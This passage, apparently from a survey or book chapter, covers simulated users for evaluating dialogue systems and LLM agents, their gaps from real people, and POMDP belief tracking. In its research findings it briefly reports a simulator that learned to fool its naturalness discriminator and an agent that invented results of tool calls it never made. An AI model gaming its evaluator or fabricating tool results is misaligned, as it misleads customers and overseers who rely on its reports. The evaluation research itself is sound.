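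However, the cross-test did not expose a flaw that all three simulators shared. Every learned strategy opened by asking for all four slots at once, because none of the simulated callers became less cooperative when asked more questions. The hand-written systems asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing slots at a time. Real callers asked four questions at once would probably answer only some of them, and the recogniser would make more errors on a long answer. A cross-test can therefore show that a strategy depends on one simulator's quirks, but a strategy that passes may still fail with real callers.

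The cross-test was still in use in 2018, when *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* found that a strategy trained on a neural-network simulator beat one trained on an agenda-based simulator, both in that test and with real users.

### A prompt instead of an agenda

To build an LLM simulator, the tester writes a prompt that tells a language model which customer to play, what that customer wants and how to behave, as in the τ-bench brief for the indebted shopper. This requires no list of acts, probabilities or recordings. Before each turn, the model receives the prompt and the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message. The conversation ends when the model outputs an agreed stop marker.

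The two designs have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Agenda-based simulator | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the goal | Unfinished items stay on the stack until the user acts on them or the system makes them unnecessary | The goal is text in a prompt, and nothing records which parts are finished |
| Variety of language | Dialogue acts, which a separate component must turn into sentences | Free text in almost any style |
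| Repeatability | Identical if the system's turns and the random seed are the same | Wording and order can differ on every run, and again when the model changes |
| Typical faults | No reply to turns its designers did not foresee; never hangs up early unless they add this | Leaks the goal, forgets or drifts from it, or takes the agent's role |

The faults of an LLM playing the customer can raise or lower an agent's score. If the customer's first message reveals something the brief says to mention only if asked, the task becomes easier because the agent no longer has to ask. If the customer forgets to request the second of two exchanges, the agent fails for not handling a request it never received. If the customer starts offering help, as language models are trained to do, the conversation no longer tests the agent.

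In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on the same τ³-bench retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer, using the benchmark's ordinary prompt. The agent's success rate ranged from 32.6% with Gemma3-27B as the customer to 56.0% with Qwen3-32B. Two companies that test the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore report very different results.

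Their remedy is to bring back the agenda, a stack of the customer's tasks. A language model first updates the stack using four operations: push, pop, modify and wait. A second step generates the message from the updated stack. The model no longer has to keep track of what it has already said, so it is less likely to leave out the second exchange.

To measure the effect, an LLM judge checked each conversation for faithfulness to the goal, obedience to the brief, completion and format. With the largest customer model tested, the combined score rose from 73.1% to 91.3% on retail tasks and from 75.1% to 87.0% on airline tasks. The same model served as judge, agent and, in this case, customer, which is not ideal, although Zheng and colleagues report that experts largely agreed with its judgments. The agent's own success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on retail tasks but fell from 47.2% to 42.4%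 on airline tasks. Removing the customer's faults can therefore raise or lower an agent's success rate, so that rate is a poor measure of a simulator's quality.

A simulated customer that follows its instructions may still not write like a person. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between staying on task and sounding natural. Assistants prompted to play users cover the goal but write polished, exhaustive messages. The best of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed for human in only 10.2% of conversations. Models fine-tuned on real users' messages sound more natural, but they drift off task, copy their instructions or stop before they have stated everything they want.

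Gul and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for both qualities. A second model, the discriminator, scored naturalness by classifying users as simulated or real. When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns, much as the strategies of 2005 had exploited their simulated callers. Retraining the discriminator every 25 steps made it harder to fool.

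UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of goals, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to end properly, avoid obvious faults, cover at least 80% of the goal and fool at least one of three detectors. Even with that lenient last condition, more than half of the conversations failed. The goals came from general chats with AI assistants, so the model might do better or worse when simulating an airline customer.

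### Uncooperative customers

The simulated callers of 2005 were too willing to answer questions, and prompted LLMs tend to be too agreeable in general. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately uncooperative simulated customer. They identified four uncooperative behaviours from marketing research and real chatbot conversations, then tested five models as agents on MultiWOZ booking tasks and τ-bench.

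Their simulator starts from an ordinary LLM customer and adds programs that keep it on task. One splits the goal into pieces and tracks which of them the customer has conveyed. Another stops the customer from leaving too soon. Further modules then add the difficult behaviour:

| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | Average fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for unavailable services | Adds three wishes that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat | 12% |
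| Tangential talk | Adds remarks or questions that suit a random persona, and complains if the agent ignores them | 29% |
| Impatience | Responds to failures and delays with insults, threats or demands to hurry, more readily each time | 11% |
| Incomplete messages | Cuts messages to a few words or breaks them off partway | 18% |

The falls are relative to each agent's success with a cooperative customer, averaged over the five models and both sets of tasks. They differ greatly between models. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini passed 45.5% of tasks with cooperative customers, 45.1% with impatient ones and 39.5% with talkative ones. GPT-4.1-nano passed 12.0% with cooperative customers and 6.8% with talkative ones. All five models were small or older, so current agents may handle difficult customers better.

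How the agents failed is more informative than the averages. When customers asked for unavailable services, Qwen3-235B more often invented the results of tool calls it had not made, which could mislead a customer even if the booking was right. Agents apologised far more to impatient customers, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed per task. The step limit also explains part of the damage from small talk, because customers complained when an agent ignored a remark, and the agent then spent more steps responding. A real customer might wait longer than 30 steps or give up sooner.

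Describing the behaviour in the prompt was much less effective than adding the modules. On the MultiWOZ tasks with two behaviours at once, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell by 1 to 9 percentage points when the customer was only prompted to be difficult, and by 7 to 17 points when the modules were added. Human judges preferred the customer with the modules in about 70% of comparisons. A tester who only writes "you are impatient" in a prompt may therefore overestimate how robust an agent is.

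Shim and colleagues also reproduced the 2005 cross-test's finding with an LLM. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It passed 91.6% of tasks with cooperative customers but only 61.2% when the customers also asked for unavailable services. Training on all four difficult behaviours raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first.

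These customers can stress-test an agent but can't predict how it will perform with real customers, because nobody estimated how often real customers behave in each way. Shim and colleagues discarded and reran any conversation in which the customer had not conveyed the whole goal, so that agents never failed for lack of information. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the simulated customers are honest. Testers still have to use the brief to specify a customer who lies, like the one who claimed Gold membership to get compensation.

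## Whether simulated users predict results with real people

A simulated customer can stand in for real ones in three ways: it may talk as they do, agents may succeed with it as often as with real customers, and competing agents may rank in the same order. Each of these needs its own evidence, because one can hold without the others. For example, if a simulated customer is so helpful that it raises every agent's success rate by 14 points, the rates are wrong but the ranking is right. An airline could still use it to choose between two agents, which mainly requires the right ranking, but not to decide whether an agent is ready for customers, which requires the right success rate.

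### Paid callers and real callers

Evaluators of telephone systems already had this problem with recruited human subjects. Let's Go, a telephone line for Pittsburgh bus information, had been answering public calls outside the transport authority's staff hours since March 2005. Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, compared 200 of these calls with 102 calls to the same system from 39 people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh. The recruits called from a quiet laboratory and had three set tasks.

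Recruits completed 80.7% of their calls and the public 67%. A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to search the timetable and then reported a result, correct or not. The recruits did better even though one of their tasks required changing buses, which the system was not designed to handle.

Recruits also stayed on the line longer and said more per turn. The public interrupted and asked for help more often, and pressed more keys. However, both groups used a similar mix of dialogue acts. Ai and colleagues concluded that recruits' calls might be good enough to train a simulator that exchanges dialogue acts, but not one that has to reproduce speech or interruptions.

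The Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010 showed that such differences can change which system wins. Black, Burger and colleagues, in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, report how three bus-timetable systems performed in a controlled test, where most callers were speech researchers, and then with the people of Pittsburgh:

| System | Success, controlled | Success, live | Word error rate, controlled | Word error rate, live |
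|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

SYS3 won the controlled test by about 15 points but lost to SYS4 by about 7 points with real callers. Both differences are roughly two and a half times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

SYS3 confirmed least often and had the shortest calls. SYS4 asked for one item at a time, which probably made real callers' answers easier to recognise. Speech researchers may have spoken clearly to either system without this guidance. The controlled test therefore did not show SYS4's main advantage, and a team that relied on that test would have deployed the worse system.

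### 451 people in place of the simulated customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison of simulated and real users for LLM agents. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and 31 simulators played the customers in the same tasks.

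To measure resemblance, Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customers' messages and compared each count with the human one:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Here *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the human value. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The researchers averaged these scores within each of four kinds of behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives, clarification, and reactions to errors.

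They then added two further scores. One records how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The other is 100 minus the calibration error, which measures whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |simulated success − human success|

The sum runs over groups of tasks, and *n*ᵦ/*N* is the share of tasks in each group. The average of all six scores is the User-Sim Index. The human column below compares the groups of people with each other:

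| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| 100 − calibration error | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

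DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 61.8.

One retail task illustrates the style and information scores. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer types "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needs eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, writes full sentences, says it doesn't remember the order number, and finishes in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

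Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observed a similar tendency in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, in which 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals and courses of study. The people more often worked towards a plan step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the 27 general-purpose simulators than with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put agents in an "easy mode". It succeeded less often with the four models fine-tuned to imitate people than with people themselves, apparently because those models followed the brief poorly.

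The 77.8% is an extreme, however. A simulator's overall success rate can't differ from the human rate by more than its calibration error, which was below 14 points for 21 of the 27 general-purpose simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. Chance could account for much of that 8.1 points, since each group of people attempted each task only once.

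A simulator can therefore produce the same success rate as real people without talking like them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored near the bottom for style but matched the human success rates as well as any simulator did. The index averages the two scores, so it is a poor guide for an evaluator who only needs a success rate.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to ask for gradual disclosure, varied tone, uncertainty and frustration, then tested the new prompt on 50 tasks. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional turns became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

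A simulated customer might still be unrealistic even if the prompt corrected every average. *AutoSim* (2026), which simulates people searching for information, therefore also tests its simulated messages with a discriminator, as Gul and colleagues did.

### What people thought of the outcomes

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They reported success slightly more often when the conversation had failed τ-bench's check (70.6%) than when it had passed (67%). They rated the remaining 33% of passing conversations as failed or only partly successful.

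Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the benchmark's check doesn't capture what users value, which is partly right. They used the original tasks, many of which had wrong answer keys, and some passes were refusals that left the customer with nothing. Of the conversations in which people said that a company rule had prevented the task and the agent had explained this clearly, 81% had passed.

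But the participants could also be wrong. A customer whose agent confirms an exchange can't tell whether the database now contains the wrong item. The programmers who agreed with over 90% of an assistant's often inaccurate answers could at least see the code, while these participants couldn't see the database. The disagreement shows that neither measure can replace the other, but someone would have to check the records to find out which was right in any particular conversation.

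LLMs are not a good substitute for the participants' opinions either. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-point scale, and was 0.83 points more willing to use it again on a five-point scale. However, it rated task completion 0.15 points lower. A company that reported GPT-5.1's ratings as customer satisfaction would overstate how satisfied its customers were.

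A lenient judge can still be useful for comparing agents if it is equally lenient to all of them. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate real conversations between people and assistants, then averaged the ratings within 27 groups, such as one assistant on one type of document. These averages correlated with the averages of people's own ratings at 0.83 for mathematics tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Training can also improve agreement with people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, at every model size, simulators trained to produce ratings agreed better with people in the same collection than prompted simulators did.

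### Users in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single simulated customer can represent different kinds of people. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each attempted four of 18 retail tasks. The American participants identified either as White speakers of Standard American English or as Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Most groups had about 40 people:

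| Group | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

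The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the gap between the dialect groups was 19 points, although one of those groups had only 22 people.

The cause is less clear. Both groups wrote messages of similar length and were about equally polite. Seshadri and colleagues relied on what people said about their everyday English and did not measure how much dialect appeared in the chats. Since every speaker of one dialect was Black and every speaker of the other was White, the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. It does show that the same agent served one group markedly worse, which a single simulated customer would not have revealed.

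The researchers deliberately chose 18 tasks with an average simulated success rate of 50%. That happens to be almost exactly the rate for real speakers of Standard American English, but it is more than 10 points above the rate for the other American group.

### How much of the miscalibration is regression to the mean

Across all American participants, Seshadri and colleagues report a calibration error of 15.1 points. They conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Part of the calibration error comes from how they grouped the tasks.

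They ran every task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks by the number of successes. They then chose three tasks from each of the six levels, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, and used the same five runs as the simulated success rate. A task that failed all five times may be impossible, or it may be one that usually fails and was unlucky in these runs. On new attempts, the average success rate of such tasks will probably be above zero, and tasks that succeeded all five times will probably do a little worse. This is regression to the mean, and it would occur even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a person.

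The size of the effect depends on how the tasks' true success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a task with *k* successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (*k* + 1)/7. That is 14% for tasks with no successes, 57% for three and 86% for five. Averaged over the six levels, a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 8.6 points. The effect would be smaller if most tasks were either nearly impossible or nearly certain.

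More than half of the reported 15.1 points could therefore come from the grouping, but the rest is harder to dismiss. American participants succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at tasks in the 0% group, where the formula predicts 14% for a perfect simulator, and on 39.0% in the 60% group, where it predicts 57%. Both results differ from the predictions by about 17 points. But each group has only three tasks, so one unusual task could cause much of the difference.

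The same arithmetic undermines a smaller finding. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty group. They took this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But if success rates were evenly spread, we would expect about 11 tasks to move even with the same prompt.

Researchers can avoid regression to the mean by using one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set for the comparison. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided it by sorting tasks by their average success across all the simulators, so luck in one simulator's runs made little difference. Regression to the mean also can't explain the gap between the American dialect groups, because both groups attempted tasks from the same set.

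### Whether role-players count as real users

The human participants in both 2026 studies were role-playing, and the older bus-line results suggest that this affects the results. It isn't obvious whether real customers would do better or worse.

Role-playing may make a task harder, because a participant has to keep track of a paragraph of instructions, while somebody who really had the problem would know what they wanted. In one brief used by Seshadri and colleagues, the customer's card has $1,131 of credit left and the order costs more than $1,160. The customer should ask to split the payment. If that is impossible, they should ask to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest version, and, as a last resort, to cancel the order.

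The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They found that the customer was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the customers' mistakes, such as misunderstanding a question, are ones that real customers also make. Others are failures to follow a brief, which real customers don't have. The "easy mode" may therefore partly reflect that LLMs follow written instructions better than people do.

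Real customers could also be harder to serve than paid participants. They may be in a hurry, know nothing about the company's rules, or give up sooner. Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations when an LLM judged that the participant had played the part badly. In a test on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable, so it may have removed some of the more difficult customers.

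Role-players are nevertheless the right comparison for the question in these studies, because giving a person and a simulator the same brief isolates the effect of replacing one with the other. The comparison doesn't show how often the agent would satisfy real customers, so an airline shouldn't treat 63.6% as a forecast.

### Whether the ranking of agents survives

Neither study can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only to check that the ranking of the simulators stayed roughly the same.

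The best evidence on whether simulated and real users produce the same ranking of assistants comes from other tasks. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowdworkers used nine assistants for mathematics tutoring or for writing documents. They then had simulated users do the same tasks and compared the assistants' rankings from real and simulated users with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. Across eleven simulator designs, the correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 for tutoring but only from 0.17 to 0.47 for writing.

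The result for writing was poor because people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82 on a scale from 1 to 10, which left hardly any order to reproduce. People clearly disliked only the two Phi-3 models. The simplest simulator's averages still had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with people's, because that measure gives more weight to large differences. In tutoring, human ratings ranged from 5.61 to 8.41, so there were differences for the simulators to detect.

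Realism made little difference to these rankings. The simulator with the highest score for tutoring wrote messages of about 90 words, while people wrote about 16. A version that imitated each person's way of interacting wrote about 24 words but ranked the assistants no better. With only nine assistants, a difference between 0.88 and 0.97 means little, but there is no sign that a simulated student has to write like a real one to be useful for identifying bad tutors.

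A test with users who had their own goals was less encouraging. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by how often the simulated users accepted or criticised their work, and compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

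The measure was Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of agents in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all 36 pairs. The best simulator, adapted from the work of Dou and colleagues, scored 0.67, so it reversed 6 pairs. Once again, the simulator that behaved most like real users overall was not the best at ranking. It scored 0.44 and reversed 10 pairs.

The real users' ranking is imperfect, because an LLM labelled their reactions and users can approve of work that is wrong. But the conversations show one way simulated users fail to reproduce that ranking. In one session, the user wants a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivers both image files, while another delivers only text prompts for generating the images elsewhere. The simulated user calls both results "perfect". If a simulated user is pleased with everything, its reactions can't be used to distinguish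 good agents from bad ones, even if its messages sound natural.

Comparing populations of simulated and real users may not expose such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether various measures detected the damage. When they forced it to stop too early, some of its similarity scores rose because the undamaged version talked for longer than real users do.

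The ranking of agents can also change when difficult customers hurt some agents more than others, as happened with SYS3 in Pittsburgh. The same could happen with modern agents, because the uncooperative customers that Shim and colleagues simulated lowered some models' success far more than others'.

### Combining simulation with a smaller human check

Despite these problems, evaluators have good reasons to keep using simulators. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, a conversation cost $5.33 to $6.50 with a person and at most 17 cents with a simulated user. A developer can also rerun every task overnight after each change to an agent, which no panel of volunteers could do. People also often disagree. Two crowdworkers who used the same assistant to write about the same topic gave it different ratings in 78.5% of cases. A simulator with a fixed prompt and model makes it easier to attribute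 a change in the score to the agent.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks, and the evaluator should report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This is sensible, but a small check can only confirm large differences. Suppose two agents average about 65% success and different people test each one. An evaluator needs about 85 conversations per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 350 conversations per agent, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,400.

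An evaluator could also use the human conversations to correct the simulated results, as Chen, Malhotra and colleagues did with predicted satisfaction. Here the correction would be the average difference between human and simulated results on the tasks that people repeated. This correction narrows the margin of error only if simulated and human customers tend to succeed on the same tasks. Seshadri and colleagues' results are not promising in that respect, since American participants did only 8 points better on tasks in the 60% group than on tasks in the 0% group.

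The choice of participants matters as much as their number. If the company had tested its agent only with speakers of Standard American English, the success rate would have matched the simulated 50% almost exactly, and the company would not have learned that the agent succeeds only 39% of the time for some customers.

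## Acting under uncertainty about the user's goal

When a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" and an agent finds two on file, the agent doesn't know which one the customer means. It can ask, which takes some of the customer's time, or charge one and risk having to undo the payment. Telephone systems faced the same choice every time a caller named a city. In the 2000s, researchers framed that choice as a calculation, using a probability for each thing the caller might want and a number for how good or bad each outcome would be.

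### A probability for every possible goal

The calculation is based on a model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Young and colleagues trace its use in dialogue to a paper from 2000, and Williams and Young developed it at length in 2007. "Partially observable" means that the system can't observe the caller's goal directly. It receives only the speech recogniser's output, which depends on the goal but may be wrong.

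A POMDP dialogue manager therefore keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each goal the caller might have. At every turn it chooses a move, earns a reward (a number that the designer attaches to moves and outcomes), and receives new output from the recogniser. It then updates the belief state with Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) = η P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the old probability of state *s*, *a* is the system's move and *o* is the recogniser's output. The sum runs over all the old states and allows for callers who change their minds. P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) is the probability of that output if the new state is *s*′, and η rescales the results to add up to 1. If the goal stays fixed, the update multiplies each goal's old probability by the probability of the output given that goal, then rescales.

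Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Torino or Trento. The recogniser outputs "Torino" with probability 0.8 if the caller means Torino, and with probability 0.3 if the caller means Trento. After one "Torino", the probability that the caller means it is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Each further "Torino" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, so a second raises the probability to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. With a flow chart that uses only the latest answer, confidence would be no higher after the third than after the first.

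Speech recognisers usually produce a ranked list of guesses, and a system can use all of them to update its belief state. Suppose a caller says "Torino" twice on a network with three cities. The first list gives Trento 0.5, Torino 0.4 and Milano 0.1, and the second gives Milano 0.5, Torino 0.4 and Trento 0.1. A system that keeps only the top guess would record Trento and then Milano. Multiplying each city's two scores and rescaling gives Torino 0.62 and the others 0.19 each, although Torino was never the top guess.

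Both calculations assume that recognition errors are independent. If a caller's accent makes "Trento" sound like "Torino", the recogniser may make the same mistake every time, and the system's confidence in the wrong city will keep rising.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a correct booking earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Asking the caller to confirm loses 1 point and always reveals the right city. If *b* is the probability that the caller wants Torino, booking Torino at once earns an average of 20*b* − 20(1 − *b*) points, while confirming first earns 20 − 1 = 19. Booking at once is therefore better only if *b* is above 0.975. If a wrong booking loses 200 points, *b* has to be above about 0.995.

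With a gain *G*, a loss *L* and a question that costs *c*, the system should act without asking if

1 − *b* < *c* / (*G* + *L*)

In other words, the chance of being wrong has to be smaller than the cost of the question divided by the difference between a right and a wrong outcome. The table applies this to repeated hearings of "Torino" and leaves out the cost of the turns already spent:

| Times heard | Probability of Torino | Book now, error loses 20 | Book now, error loses 200 | Confirm first |
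|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 9.1 | −40.0 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 15.1 | −7.1 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 19.2 | 15.7 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 19 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 19 |

After four or five hearings, the same evidence justifies booking at the lower stakes but not at the higher ones.

Real confirmations are less reliable because the system can mishear the answer. If it interprets 95% of yes and no answers correctly, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, about as much as three more hearings of "Torino". The system then has to plan several turns ahead, including what it would do after each possible answer. A learned dialogue strategy approximates this by assigning a move to each belief state to maximise the expected total reward over the whole conversation.

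### From two cities to a working system

Even a moderately sized dialogue system can have more than 10 billion possible states, as Young and colleagues point out, so nobody can apply the update formula directly. Researchers at Cambridge developed two approximations. Their Hidden Information State (HIS) system groups goals together until the caller mentions something that distinguishes them, then splits the group. Their Bayesian Update of Dialogue State (BUDS) system keeps separate probabilities for each slot, with limited links between them.

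Both then compress the belief state before choosing a move. The HIS strategy uses little more than the probabilities of the two most likely interpretations to choose among about ten kinds of move, such as asking, confirming or offering a venue. Even so, training it took around 100,000 simulated conversations.

The usual reward was 20 points for a successful conversation, minus 1 for each turn. Young and colleagues justify this by noting that success and length are typically the strongest predictors in PARADISE studies. But those studies differed on how much weight time should have, and this reward always treats one success as equal to 20 turns.

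It also makes a wrong answer no worse than no answer, since both miss the 20 points. In the booking example, setting *L* to 0 lowers the threshold to 0.95, which three hearings of "Torino" almost reach. Treating the two failures alike does little harm if the system is recommending a pub, but an agent trained on the same reward to issue refunds would have no reason to give up rather than pay the wrong person.

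Designers can also keep some decisions out of the reward. Young and colleagues describe systems in which hand-written rules list the moves allowed at each point, and the learned strategy selects only from those. For instance, a rule can require the system to obtain a password before it transfers money, so the system can't learn to skip that step even if it is rewarded for speed. Such rules also speed up learning, although a badly written one may exclude the best move.

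### Trials with people

*Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise* (Gašić, Keizer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether belief tracking helps real users. Thirty-six people tried to find hotels, bars and restaurants in an invented town. Each person did twelve tasks, one for each combination of four dialogue managers and three levels of background noise, which the participants also heard through headphones. Two managers kept a belief state and two kept only the most likely interpretation. In each pair, one manager used a hand-written strategy and the other a trained one. A task was a full success if the user got a suitable venue and all the requested details, or correctly learned that no such venue existed.

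| What the manager keeps | Strategy | Full success | Turns | Success reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest interpretation | hand-written | 64.8% | 5.9 | 78% |
| Likeliest interpretation | trained | 65.7% | 6.2 | 78% |
| Belief state | hand-written | 63.9% | 8.6 | 71% |
| Belief state | trained | 78.7% | 6.4 | 83% |

The manager that combined a belief state with training did better than the other three by 13 to 15 points, slightly more than two standard errors. Neither the belief state nor training helped much alone. The belief-state manager with a hand-written strategy took the most turns and succeeded least often, perhaps because good rules for acting on probabilities are hard to write.

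The trial was too small to test the main claim about POMDPs, that their advantage grows as recognition gets worse. Each manager had only 36 conversations at each noise level, and Gašić and colleagues estimated that they would need at least ten times as much data. In simulated conversations with BUDS, which Young and colleagues reproduce, a conventional manager did as well as the belief-state managers when recognition errors were rare but fell behind as errors became common.

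The 2010 live test with real callers to a Pittsburgh bus line gives some support for belief tracking. SYS1, which was hand-built, did slightly better at low word error rates, while SYS3 and SYS4, both POMDP systems, did better at high ones. But SYS3 succeeded much less often in the live test than in the controlled one, despite its belief tracking.

### Users' own reports as the reward

A system that learns from real users needs to know which conversations succeeded, but in the 2008 trial, users' own reports of success were only weakly correlated with measured success.

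In 2011 the Cambridge group nevertheless tried using such reports as the reward. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction with human*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues had 252 crowdworkers call a version of HIS that covered about 400 venues in Cambridge. After each call, the user pressed 1 if the task had succeeded and 0 if not. The system began by choosing moves at random and revised its strategy after every call. To learn faster, it estimated the uncertainty in each move's value and used this to explore moves that might turn out well.

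After 680 calls, users reported success about as often as they did with a strategy trained on a simulator. But the experiment continued to 2,960 calls, and from about call 1,500 users' reports diverged from objective success. Over the whole experiment, users reported success in 76.9% of calls, but only 53.8% were fully complete.

Gašić and colleagues compared these calls with two smaller sets, one from a system that chose moves at random and one from the simulator-trained system:

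| Strategy | Calls | Fully complete | Complete calls that users rated successful | Incomplete calls that users rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 114 | 17.7% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from users | 2,960 | 53.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on a simulator | 466 | 63.7% | 94% | 68% |

As the system improved, users became less likely to recognise a failure. Gašić and colleagues think that erratic behaviour makes failure obvious, and that users give a sensible-sounding system the benefit of the doubt. Part of the decline in recognition may have another cause. A call counted as incomplete if the user forgot to ask for the postcode, and a better system probably leaves more of these minor failures and fewer in which it recommends the wrong pub. Still, users of a fluent LLM agent will probably find failures at least as hard to recognise.

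In simulation, giving the wrong reward after 30% of conversations also reduced success much more than error rates of up to 50% in the user's input. This makes sense because a system can recover from mishearing a city by asking again, but if it is wrongly told that it succeeded, it learns to repeat whatever it did.

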